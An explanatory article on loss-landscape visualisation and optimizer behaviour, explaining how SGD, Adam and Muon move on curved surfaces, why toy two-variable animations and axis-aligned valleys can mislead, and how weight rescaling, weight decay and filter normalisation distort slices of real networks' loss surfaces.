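# Loss-landscape plots and optimizer behaviour: what they show about adaptive methods and what they cannot

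## What is a loss landscape, and how do adaptive optimizers move on it?

A loss landscape is the training loss of a neural network, viewed as a function of all the network's parameters. A neural network is a mathematical function, built in layers, that turns an input such as an image or a passage of text into a prediction. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it, most of them entries of large matrices. The training loss measures how wrong the predictions are on the training data. In the notation of Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, it is

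L(θ) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, m is the number of training examples, and ℓ is the error on one example xᵢ whose correct answer is yᵢ.

If a network had only two parameters, its loss landscape would be a relief map on which each point is a pair of parameter values and the height is the loss. The goal of training is to reach low ground from a random starting point, and the optimizer is the rule that determines each move. Real networks have far more parameters, and so far more directions to move in. The language model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to its developer (Kimi, 2026).

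### Gradients, minibatches and the learning rate

The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so the simplest optimizer steps the opposite way. Computing it exactly requires a pass through all the training data, which is slow, so optimizers estimate it from a minibatch, a small random sample that changes at every step. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (Altinel, 2025) gives 64, 128 and 256 examples as typical sizes. Language models use much larger batches. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) per step, or about 25 million tokens.

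The learning rate, written η, sets the length of the step and usually changes during training. For example, NVIDIA raised it to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 200 billion tokens, held it there, and cut it a hundredfold over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens.

Together these pieces make up stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Strictly, SGD computes each step from a single example, but people also use the name for minibatches.

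### Curvature: the Hessian, sharpness and trace

How long a step can safely be depends on how strongly the surface bends. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss: each entry gives the rate at which the slope in one parameter changes as another parameter (or the same one) moves. Consider a loss with two parameters,

L(x, y) = 50x² + ½y²

The slopes are 100x and y, so the Hessian has the rows (100, 0) and (0, 1). Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the surface's principal axes, here 100 along x and 1 along y. The largest eigenvalue, 100, is the sharpness, and the sum of the eigenvalues, 101, is the trace. The two are close in this example, but they can be very different in a large network. For example, a surface with a million directions of curvature 1 has a sharpness of 1 and a trace of a million.

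This surface is a long, narrow valley, and SGD moves along it slowly because the steep direction, x, limits the learning rate for both directions. Each step multiplies x by (1 − 100η) and y by (1 − η). With η = 0.019, x overshoots the valley floor but ends each step 10% closer to it, while y shrinks by only 1.9% a step and takes about 36 steps to halve. With η = 0.021, x overshoots and ends each step 10% farther from the floor, so training diverges. The learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the sharpness, which here is 2/100 = 0.02.

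For a general loss, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, approximate the effect of a single update Z as

decrease in loss ≈ ⟨G, Z⟩ − ½⟨Z, H[Z]⟩

where G is the gradient and H the Hessian. The first term is the gain from going downhill and the second is a penalty for curvature along the step. From the point (1, 1) in the valley, an SGD step with η = 0.01 has a first term of 100.01 and a penalty of 50.00, and the loss drops from 50.5 to 0.49.

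Researchers estimate a few eigenvalues of a large network's Hessian, or the curvature along one chosen direction, because the full matrix is too big to write out. For the 124-million-parameter model that Wang and colleagues studied, it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, and that model is among the largest in which researchers have measured curvature during language-model pretraining.

### The update rules

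Altinel's review covers 25 optimizers introduced between 1951 and 2026. The five below are enough to understand most landscape comparisons. The first four rules follow Altinel, and the last follows Wang and colleagues. Lower-case w and g are the weights and the minibatch gradient, and operations on them apply to each parameter separately. Capital W and G are a whole weight matrix and its gradient.

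| Optimizer | Update | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | w ← w − ηg | Moves against the gradient, with one learning rate for all parameters |
| Momentum | v ← γv − ηg, then w ← w + v | Carries over part of the previous step, so consistent slopes add up and alternating ones cancel |
| RMSprop | b ← βb + (1 − β)g², then w ← w − ηg/√(b + ε) | Divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its own gradient |
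| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², then w ← w − ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε) | Combines a running average of the gradient with RMSprop's division |
| Muon | B ← μB + G, then W ← W − ηUVᵀ, where B = USVᵀ | Gives every direction in a matrix's update the same strength |

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The usual settings are γ = 0.9 for momentum, β = 0.9 for RMSprop, and β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 for Adam. Both of Adam's averages start at zero and are too small at first, so at step t Adam corrects them to m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). Kingma and Ba (2014) derived this correction in *Adam* and warned that initial steps could be much larger without it. At the usual settings, the uncorrected first step would be about 3.2 times too long.

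On Adam's first step, after bias correction, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so every parameter moves by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. At the point (1, 1) in the valley above, SGD would move x a hundred times as far as y, while Adam would move them equally.

This rescaling of each parameter's step is what people usually mean by "adaptive". Its effect depends on how the valley lies relative to the axes. If the same valley is turned by 45 degrees, the Hessian has the rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). The eigenvalues are still 100 and 1, but both parameters now have gradients of about the same size, so dividing each gradient by its typical size does little to separate the steep direction from the gentle one. The matrix that an optimizer multiplies the gradient by is called a preconditioner, and Adam's is diagonal, with one entry per parameter. The curvature that limits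 Adam's steps is therefore the curvature after this rescaling, which can differ a great deal from the raw sharpness.

Muon (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is designed for the hidden layers of networks and rescales whole matrices. Any matrix breaks down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to one. For example, the gradient matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2. Adam's first step moves all four entries by the same amount, which gives an update with singular values in the proportion 2 to 0, so the weaker direction is lost. Muon's first step is η times the identity matrix, which keeps both directions at equal strength. In general, AdamW, a variant of Adam, approximately takes the sign of each entry, while Muon takes the matrix version of the sign (*Post-Training Science for Supervised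 Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so implementations approximate the result with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses repeated matrix multiplications. The recipe in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. Each round then replaces every singular value *s* with *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵. In the first eight rounds *a* is 3.4445, which raises small values quickly, taking 0.01 to roughly 0.03, 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09 in four rounds. Those coefficients do not make the values converge to 1, so the last two rounds use (2, −1.5, 0.5), which takes 0.9 to 1.002.

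Many recipes rescale Muon's update to make its steps comparable with Adam's. An n × m matrix whose singular values all equal one has entries of typical size 1/√max(n, m), so without rescaling, each weight in a larger matrix would change less. Multiplying the update by 0.2√max(n, m) removes this effect. PyTorch, a neural network library, offers this rescaling as an option, and according to its documentation, Muon can then reuse a learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW.

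### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Weight decay pulls all weights toward zero during training. The older method adds a multiple of the weights, λw, to the gradient. Under SGD, this is the same as shrinking the weights slightly at every step, since w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

Under Adam, an L2 penalty differs from weight decay because the term the penalty adds to the gradient is also divided by the gradient's typical size. Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ is 0.1, and their gradients have typical sizes of 100 and 1. The penalty then pulls the first weight toward zero by about 0.001 times the learning rate, and the second by about 0.1 times, so weights with large gradients barely decay. AdamW avoids this by shrinking all weights by the same proportion in a separate step, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against plain Adam for language models for this reason.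 DeepSeek's version of Muon also applies the decay separately.

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to unit variance across the minibatch, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the overall size of the weights feeding into it has no effect on the predictions. Doubling those weights leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the loss surface around them flatter, because a change of fixed length is now a smaller fraction of the weights. Weight decay changes the size of the weights, so it can change how a minimum looks on a plot without changing what the network does.

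### Which optimizers large models use

Adam was the default for language models for about a decade, as Wang and colleagues note. Among developers who publish their models' weights, reports from 2025 and 2026 show a shift to Muon. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, finds that most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models now use it for their weight matrices. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a component called the router picks which.)

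In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) trained a model of 1.04 trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens using Muon with one safeguard. In a smaller trial with plain Muon, the raw scores that attention layers use to weigh tokens against each other had quickly risen above 1,000, a level that often leads to sudden spikes in the loss. The team added a rule that shrinks the weights that produce the scores whenever a score passes 100, and the full run had no spikes. DeepSeek chose Muon for most of its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, citing faster convergence and more stable training. Kimi K3 uses a variant that treats each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, as a separate matrix.

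Models described as "trained with Muon" nearly always use a mixture of optimizers. DeepSeek kept the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the prediction head and the normalisation weights on AdamW. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, with a separate learning rate for each group. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) also kept the router on AdamW, because Muon made it unstable early in training. Hernanz found the opposite in small models: moving the router to AdamW raised the loss slightly at every seed. Those models had roughly 50 to 2,000 times fewer active parameters than the others discussed here, so the difference in scale may explain the disagreement.

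NVIDIA still used AdamW for Nemotron 3 Super, with a weight decay of 0.1 and β₂ = 0.95, and kept the recipe for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) apart from a few changes such as a new learning-rate schedule.

None of these recipes uses plain SGD, though it does appear in research on loss landscapes. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on the small CIFAR-10 dataset using SGD with a form of momentum, and later work often follows their method of drawing loss surfaces. Much of what people picture as a loss landscape comes from networks like these, which are far smaller than current language models and were trained with a different optimizer.

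### Why people draw the landscape

A loss curve gives one number per step. It shows which optimizer reached a lower loss or got there sooner, but not where in parameter space either one went. The location matters because two optimizers can reach the same training loss and still perform differently on new data. Li and colleagues list the optimizer, batch size and learning rate among the choices that affect how well a solution generalises, and researchers still dispute whether SGD generalises better than Adam.

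A plot can show at most two dimensions of parameter space, plus the loss as height. Slices and projections are two ways to get down to that from millions or trillions of dimensions. A slice shows the true loss on a line or plane through parameter space. A projection maps a point or path onto a chosen line or plane. Both leave out nearly all the directions in which the optimizer could move. A slice also takes more computation, because each plotted point requires a pass through the training data, whereas a projection needs only the saved weights and simple arithmetic.

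Readers of a loss-landscape plot usually want to know which path the optimizer took from its starting point and whether another optimizer would have taken a different one. They also want to know which region it ended in, whether that region is flat or sharp, and whether it is cut off from where the other optimizer stopped. The cause of any difference is the hardest thing to read from a plot. It could be the shape of the surface, the rescaling of the steps or minibatch noise.

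## What do animations of optimizers on two-variable surfaces show?

Many people first encounter optimizers in animations of coloured dots moving across a curved surface. The surface is a formula in two variables, with no neural network involved, and each dot follows one optimizer's update rule. Alec Radford, a machine-learning researcher, made a well-known set covering SGD, momentum, RMSprop and three related methods, but not Adam. The blog post *Alec Radford's animations for optimization algorithms* (2015) reproduces his captions.

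Two formulas recur in such pictures. The first is the Beale function,

B(x, y) = (1.5 − x + xy)² + (2.25 − x + xy²)² + (2.625 − x + xy³)²

It has its minimum at (3, 0.5), where its value is zero, and it rises very steeply elsewhere: its value is about 14 at (1, 1) and about 26,000 at (−3.5, −3.5). The second is the Rosenbrock function,

R(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)²

The Rosenbrock function has its minimum at (1, 1), in a curved valley whose floor follows y = x². The eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum are about 1,002 and 0.4, so the surface there curves about 2,500 times as strongly across the valley as along it.

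These animations show the whole function, rather than a slice or projection of it, because it has only two variables. However, the loss of a real network may not resemble these surfaces.

### What the pictures teach correctly

Oscillation is the easiest effect to see. In Radford's "long valley" animation, SGD barely moves, and momentum swings from wall to wall until it builds up speed along the floor. As described in the previous section, this happens because the steep direction limits the learning rate for both. Starting from (1, 1) on the Beale function, Altinel counted 921 steps for SGD and 77 for momentum. Nesterov acceleration, which computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the weights, took 61.

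Momentum also overshoots. On a steady slope with γ = 0.9, its steps grow to ten times the length of SGD's, and it keeps much of that speed for a while after the slope reverses. In Altinel's comparison using Nadam, a version of Adam with Nesterov acceleration, raising the decay rate of the gradient average from 0.90 to 0.99 cut the number of steps from 1,058 to 312, but the path overshot heavily.

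Optimizers that divide the gradient by its typical size keep a steadier pace on steep walls and on nearly level ground. Radford notes in the caption for the Beale function that momentum methods "shoot off and bounce around" because the first gradients are large, while RMSprop copes better. How an optimizer combines past gradients also matters. Adagrad, a forerunner of RMSprop, divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, which can only grow, so its steps keep shrinking. Starting from (−1, −1), Altinel's Adagrad run took 8,719 steps and the RMSprop run took 450.

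### A valley along the axes, and the same valley turned

The valley from the previous section, f(x, y) = (100x² + y²)/2, shows how much an animation can depend on the choice of axes. At the starting point (1, 1) the gradient is (100, 1), so gradient descent's first step goes almost straight across the valley. Adam's first step is equally long in x and y, so it points straight at the minimum, (0, 0).

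Adam's later steps stay on that line. Multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by the same constant scales m̂ and √v̂ equally, so the constant cancels in the update, apart from the effect of the tiny ε. The factor of 100 therefore drops out, x and y get the same update at every step, and Adam moves along the diagonal as if the valley were a round bowl. On the same plot, gradient descent with a learning rate near its limit zigzags.

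Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are a = (x − y)/√2 and b = (x + y)/√2, and the function becomes

f(a, b) = 25(a + b)² + ¼(b − a)²

The surface is the same, but the starting point is now (0, 1.41) and the gradient there is (70.0, 71.4). Gradient descent takes the same path over the surface as before. Adam's first step is again −η in each coordinate, but in the new coordinates this step goes straight across the valley, covering 1.41η along the steep direction and nothing along the shallow one. With η = 0.1, the second step covers 0.14 along the steep direction and about 0.00001 along the shallow one. The steep direction now dominates both components of the gradient, so Adam divides them by nearly the same number and the imbalance between the two directions remains. Adam's apparent advantage came from the valley lying along the axes.

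Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that, in general, rotating the loss rotates SGD's path with it, because the gradient at every point turns by the same angle. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's different behaviour to its squaring of gradients. Squaring the entries of (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5). Adam's path changes in the same way as the loss only when the axes are reordered or their signs are flipped.

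An experiment with two V-shaped valleys gave the same result. In *HVAdam*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran several optimizers on 4√2|x| + (√2/10)|y| and on the same function rotated by 45 degrees. After 1,500 iterations, Adam and its variant AdaBelief had a lower loss than SGD with momentum on the original function. On the rotated one, all three had very similar losses.

The floor of the Rosenbrock valley runs parallel to the x axis at x = 0 and at about 63 degrees to it at the minimum. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) tested Adam on a 50-variable version of the function with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam reached the valley quickly and then moved along it very slowly, as expected in a valley at an angle to the axes.

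In a real network each axis is a single weight, and steep directions need not line up with the axes. To test how much the axes matter, Maes and colleagues rotated the gradient, let Adam compute an update from it, and rotated that update back before applying it. A full rotation matrix would be far too large, so they combined many small rotations with shuffles of the parameters. Randomly rotating the whole parameter space slowed the training of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by 16% and that of a 22-million-parameter vision transformer by 96%, but it barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier.

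Adam benefits from the natural axes of transformers, though they are not the best ones available. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that Adam trained a GPT-2 model significantly worse on a randomly rotated loss. But when Maes and colleagues rotated GPT-2's weight matrices to match the singular directions of the gradient, Adam trained faster than on the original axes. How much an axis-aligned toy valley overstates Adam's advantage therefore depends on the network and cannot be determined from the toy plot.

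### Toy surfaces as evidence for new optimizers

Papers that introduce optimizers still use these surfaces as evidence for the new methods. *Dynamically Weighted Momentum with Adaptive Step Sizes for Efficient Deep Network Training* (2025) compares its method with Adam and Adagrad on the two-variable Rosenbrock function, where the new method ends closest to the minimum after 1,000 iterations. *The Optimiser Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) uses five test functions, and one of the paper's own optimizers is the only method that finds the minimum of all five. Zhang, Wu and colleagues make the broadest claim. Their optimizer, HVAdam, performed best on all four of their test functions, which they say largely cover the terms found in loss functions generally, and they expect it to do well on "most deep-learning problems".

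The paths in these animations depend heavily on the learning rates. Zhang, Wu and colleagues gave every optimizer a learning rate of 0.001, but the same rate produces different step sizes in different methods. From (1, 1) in the valley above, SGD's first step at 0.001 moves x by 0.1 and y by 0.001, while Adam's moves both by 0.001. Raising SGD's rate to 0.01 would bring x to the valley floor in one step and move y ten times as far.

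In *Anon*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a different learning rate for each method. For one figure, they say they did this to make the directions of the paths easier to see, which is reasonable for an illustration. But they present another set of paths, on a compressed Beale function, ln(1 + B)/10, as "Empirical Validations", and infer from them that their optimizer may reach new and better regions when it trains a network. *The Optimiser Hidden in Plain Sight* chooses settings in a better way, by searching the same ranges of shared settings for every method.

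The clearest case of a toy result failing to carry over is in *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization of Deep Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its optimizer, InvAdam, multiplies the averaged gradient by √v̂, whereas Adam divides by it, so InvAdam takes long steps where gradients are large. On the first step in the valley above, it would move x 10,000 times as far as y. InvAdam is meant to leave sharp minima, which are narrow pits in the loss, and settle in flat ones.

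Shi and colleagues ran Adam and InvAdam on two surfaces with two parameters each. One was defined by their own formula, and the other was the Eggholder function, a standard test surface with many local minima. Adam soon settled in a sharp minimum, while InvAdam travelled further and stopped in a flat one. They conclude that InvAdam is better at finding flat minima.

The same paper tests InvAdam alone on a real network, training the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Training ended with a loss of 4.58 and a validation accuracy of 2.0%. The network had learned almost nothing, since giving every class the same probability would produce a loss of 4.61 and an accuracy of about 1%. Shi and colleagues suggest that long steps make the parameters oscillate. Steps could also be too short, because InvAdam's step scales roughly with the square of the gradient. A weight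 with a steady gradient of 0.001 would move by only a millionth of the learning rate per step.

They recommend DualAdam, which starts as InvAdam and shifts gradually to Adam over the first 12,500 steps. It reached 71.8% in the same validation test. In their main comparison on CIFAR-100, DualAdam reached 75.3% test accuracy with ResNet-18, against 72.6% for Adam. These runs are the evidence for DualAdam, and the paths on the two-variable surfaces add little to it.

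Shi and colleagues' theory does not explain the toy paths either. It models the weights as a particle that minibatch noise eventually knocks out of a minimum, and it predicts that InvAdam's escape time falls faster than Adam's as the minimum gets sharper. A test function such as Eggholder has no minibatches, so unless the experimenter adds noise, any escape must come from step length and momentum. Both depend on the chosen settings, which the paper leaves to a supplementary file.

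An animation can include gradient noise. In Radford's "noisy moons" animation, each optimizer trains a small classifier on minibatch gradients, while the plotted surface is the error averaged over the whole dataset. Momentum smooths out the noise but overshoots somewhat.

### From two variables to millions

Altinel ran six recent optimizers on the Beale function and then used them to train a language model with 1.9 million parameters. The order changed almost completely:

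| Optimizer | Steps to the minimum on Beale | Validation loss of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 336 | 1.662 |
| Adan | 593 | 1.480 |
| NorMuon | 1,516 | 1.819 |
| Muon | 1,985 | 1.816 |
| ScheduleFree+ | 2,099 | 1.644 |
| Lion | 2,130 | 1.407 |

Lion, which steps by the sign of an averaged gradient, was the slowest on the Beale function and the best on the language model. Altinel chose the starting points on Beale to make differences between the paths visible, and warns against using either experiment as a general ranking. The language-model test was also small, so Muon's poor result there is weak evidence of how it performs on the much larger models that developers now train with it.

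Two variables are too few to show what Muon does. Muon evens out the singular values of the update matrix, but two variables written as a column give a matrix with only one singular value, so Muon reduces to momentum with a step of fixed length.

A two-variable surface also cannot represent a loss with a few steep directions and very many nearly flat ones. Suppose the valley had one direction x with curvature 100 and 10,000 directions yᵢ with curvature 0.01, and every coordinate started at 1. The steep direction would contribute 50 to the loss, and the flat ones 0.005 each, or 50 in total. Gradient descent would still need a learning rate below 0.02 to stay stable along x, so each yᵢ would take at least about 3,500 steps to halve. A plot of x and one yᵢ would show the loss falling from 50.005 to nearly zero once x reached the valley floor, although about half of the true loss would remain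 in the directions not plotted.

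## How is a slice of a real network's loss surface drawn, and how does weight scale distort it?

To draw a slice, Li and colleagues start from a centre θ*, usually the trained weights, and choose two directions, d₁ and d₂, each with one entry per weight. The height of the plot is

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αd₁ + βd₂)

for every pair of values α and β on a grid. At α = 0.5 and β = 0, for example, each weight has moved by half of its entry in d₁, and the plot shows the loss of the network with those altered weights. A single direction gives a curve instead of a surface.

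Li and colleagues' default grid of 51 × 51 points requires running the network over the data 2,601 times, which took about an hour on four GPUs for ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers. Doubling the resolution along both axes quadruples the number of runs. In *GradVis*, Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019) used only 512 images per point to save time, and drew a 50 × 50 plot of the smaller ResNet-32 in 320 seconds.

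### Choosing the directions

A slice usually spans two random directions, with every entry drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so the picture depends on the draw. When Li and colleagues plotted a nine-layer classifier along ten random directions, the curves were very close in shape. Repeated surface plots of a 56-layer network without skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it) differed visibly, though all looked chaotic. Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, call this dependence a significant limitation and propose a roughness index computed from random lines.

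Three trained networks of the same architecture, say one each from SGD, Adam and Muon, fix a plane that contains all of them. If their weights are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, the axes are

d₁ = θ₂ − θ₁

d₂ = (θ₃ − θ₁) − c·d₁, where c = ⟨θ₃ − θ₁, d₁⟩ / ⟨d₁, d₁⟩

Subtracting c·d₁ makes the axes perpendicular. All three networks then appear at their true positions and true losses, whereas a random plane through one of them would almost certainly miss the other two. But any three points lie on a plane, so appearing in the same plot is not evidence that the networks are similar.

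Plots along Hessian eigenvectors show the directions of strongest curvature. The Lanczos algorithm can find the top few without writing out the Hessian, because it needs only products of the Hessian with a vector. *PyHessian* (2019) uses the top two to compare image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, and *Landscaper* (2026) plots the loss along them over a distance of 0.05 in 51 steps. The software in Gabdullin's *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) also offers Adam's running averages as axes.

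### Which loss, on which data

A plot that uses only part of the data has to use the same part at every grid point. With a fresh minibatch at each point, neighbouring heights would differ by chance, and a smooth surface would look rough. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) fixes one batch for this reason. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same 1,024 training images at all 1,600 grid points.

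The choice of loss can change the shape of the surface. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of language models along random lines and plotted benchmark scores. The coding score of Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 up to α = 0.002, fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and reached zero at 0.006, which plots as a basin with a flat floor and steep walls. A benchmark based on the likelihood of the answers gave a smooth surface. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, small changes in probability don't affect the score until an answer switches between the two. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the basin, because inside it the wording often changes while the answers stay correct.

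Weight decay raises a similar problem. According to *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), plots of the plain loss on clean data give incorrect results, because training minimises the loss on augmented data (images that have been randomly cropped or altered) plus an L2 penalty. Plotting this combined objective works for SGD with an L2 penalty. But AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step that does not correspond to any fixed penalty, so a plot with the penalty added would show a surface that AdamW was not descending.

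Drawing a slice also requires deciding how to treat batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer uses the current minibatch's mean and variance during training (train mode) and stored running averages of both afterwards (eval mode). Once the weights are moved to draw the plot, the stored averages no longer fit them. For a line between two trained networks, Li and colleagues interpolate the stored averages along with the weights, since otherwise the plot would not reproduce the networks' losses at its two ends. For random directions, they leave all batch-normalisation parameters unchanged.

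### Rescaled weights, same network

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If one layer's weights are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's are divided by 10, the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the curvature measured by the Hessian still changes, falling by a factor of 100 within the enlarged layer and rising by a factor of 100 within the shrunken one.

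A network with two weights shows the effect. Let the prediction be w₂·ReLU(w₁x), with one training example x = 1 whose correct answer is 1. For positive w₁, the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and the same prediction for every input. At (1, 1), the Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and eigenvalues 2 and 0. At (10, 0.1), it has rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 100) and eigenvalues 100.01 and 0. On a slice along w₂, a step of 0.1 from the first point raises the loss to 0.005, while the same step from the second raises it to 0.5.

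Dinh and colleagues proved that, for such a network, every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has a counterpart that makes the same predictions but is arbitrarily sharp. The two generalise equally well, so raw sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues of the Hessian can grow at once. The proof does not show that training ever reaches these sharp minima.

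### A reversal caused by weight decay

Li and colleagues showed that ordinary training settings can produce the same illusion. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192 images, for the same number of passes through the data. They then plotted the loss along the straight line through the two sets of trained weights.

Without weight decay, the small-batch solution was in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter. The small-batch solution had the lower test error in both cases, so the plots would have supported opposite conclusions about flatness and generalisation.

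The cause was the size of the weights. With batch normalisation, scaling up a filter (the weights that produce one output channel) leaves the predictions unchanged but flattens the surface, so tripling the filter's length cuts the curvature to a ninth. A batch of 128 gives 64 times as many updates per pass through the data as a batch of 8,192. Without weight decay, those extra updates made the small-batch weights larger and the surface around them flatter. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every update, so when it was used, the small-batch weights ended up smaller and the surface around them looked sharper. When Li and colleagues plotted the size of the weights against the number of updates instead of passes, it changed at the same rate for both batch sizes.

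Geometry explains the growth without weight decay. Changing the length of a batch-normalised filter w does not change the loss, so the slope along w is zero and the gradient g is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, a plain SGD step always makes the filter longer:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

The same distortion can affect comparisons between optimizers, because their steps differ in length. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, Adam's first step is about 1,024η long, and Muon's is 32η, or about 205η with the rescaling factor 0.2√max(n, m). Learning rates and weight decay differ as well, so two optimizers can easily end with weights of different sizes. On a raw slice, the one with larger weights will tend to look flatter, even if its solution is no better. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with ResNet-56, which they trained with both SGD and Adam.

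### Filter normalisation

Their remedy is to scale the plotting directions to the weights:

1. Draw a random Gaussian direction d with one entry per weight.
2. For each filter j of each layer i, replace the matching part of d by d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) · ‖θ_ij‖.
3. Set the entries for batch-normalisation parameters to zero.
4. Repeat for the other direction and evaluate the loss on the grid.

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. In a fully connected layer, a filter is the set of weights coming into one neuron. After this step, α measures change relative to the size of the weights. A random direction is almost perpendicular to a filter with many weights, so the filter turns by about 6 degrees at α = 0.1, and at α = 1 it turns by 45 degrees and becomes 41% longer.

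With filter normalisation, the VGG-9 solutions differed much less than before. The large-batch ones looked slightly sharper and had higher test error, with and without weight decay. Li and colleagues also tried rescaling each layer of d, rather than each filter, to the length of the matching weights. They rejected this method because it made one solution look flatter than another that had lower test error. Choosing the method by how well it tracks test error is reasonable, but it weakens the plots as independent evidence that flat minima generalise.

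Filter normalisation fully removes the effect of two kinds of rescaling on the plot. Suppose first that one layer grows by a factor c and the next shrinks by c. Each filter's part of d scales with the filter, so the perturbed layers are c(θ₁ + αd₁) and (θ₂ + αd₂)/c, where the subscripts now number the layers. The factors cancel as before, so the plot stays exactly the same. Suppose instead that a filter feeding into batch normalisation grows by c. Then θ_ij + αd_ij also grows by c, and batch normalisation in train mode removes the factor.

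### Rescaling a single neuron

Filter normalisation fails when only one neuron is rescaled. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) describes how, in a ReLU network, the weights into any hidden neuron can grow by a factor while the weights out of it shrink by the same factor, without changing the network's output. The incoming weights form one filter, so filter normalisation handles them correctly. But each outgoing weight belongs to a different filter in the next layer, which also contains weights from other neurons, so filter normalisation cannot adjust for that weight separately.

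Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, give a small example of such a change, with two layers of two neurons. Before rescaling, the matrices are

W₁ = (1, 2; 3, 4) and W₂ = (5, 6; 7, 8)

where semicolons separate rows, and each row is a filter. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 gives

W₁ = (0.1, 0.2; 3, 4) and W₂ = (50, 6; 70, 8)

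The rescaling leaves the function unchanged but lengthens the first row of W₂ from √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 to √(50² + 6²) = 50.4. Filter normalisation therefore makes the random changes to both entries in that row 6.4 times as large. Nothing offsets this increase for the entry 6, which belongs to the neuron that was not rescaled, so its contribution to the plot's curvature rises about 42-fold. A factor larger than 10 would make the plot sharper still, and there is no limit to how sharp it can become.

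Batch normalisation does not solve this problem. Its layers usually apply a learned scale and shift to each channel, and these can shrink while the outgoing weights grow to compensate. An L2 penalty limits the problem. If a neuron's incoming weights have length a and its outgoing weights length b, multiplying the first by c and dividing the second by c makes their penalty proportional to c²a² + b²/c². This is smallest when the two rescaled lengths are equal, so SGD with an L2 penalty favours balanced neurons. Adam weakens the penalty on weights with large gradients, so the balance can differ.

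This complicates comparisons such as the one in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026), which draws slices around solutions found by Adam and Muon, using normalised directions. For two of its networks, PointNet and DGCNN, Adam's slices have more irregular contours than Muon's. For a third, EGNN, both are regular. Because the directions are normalised, an overall difference in weight size is unlikely to explain the irregular contours, but a difference in how the neurons are balanced might. The paper presents the slices as qualitative views and notes that they measure something related, but not identical, to its curvature figures.

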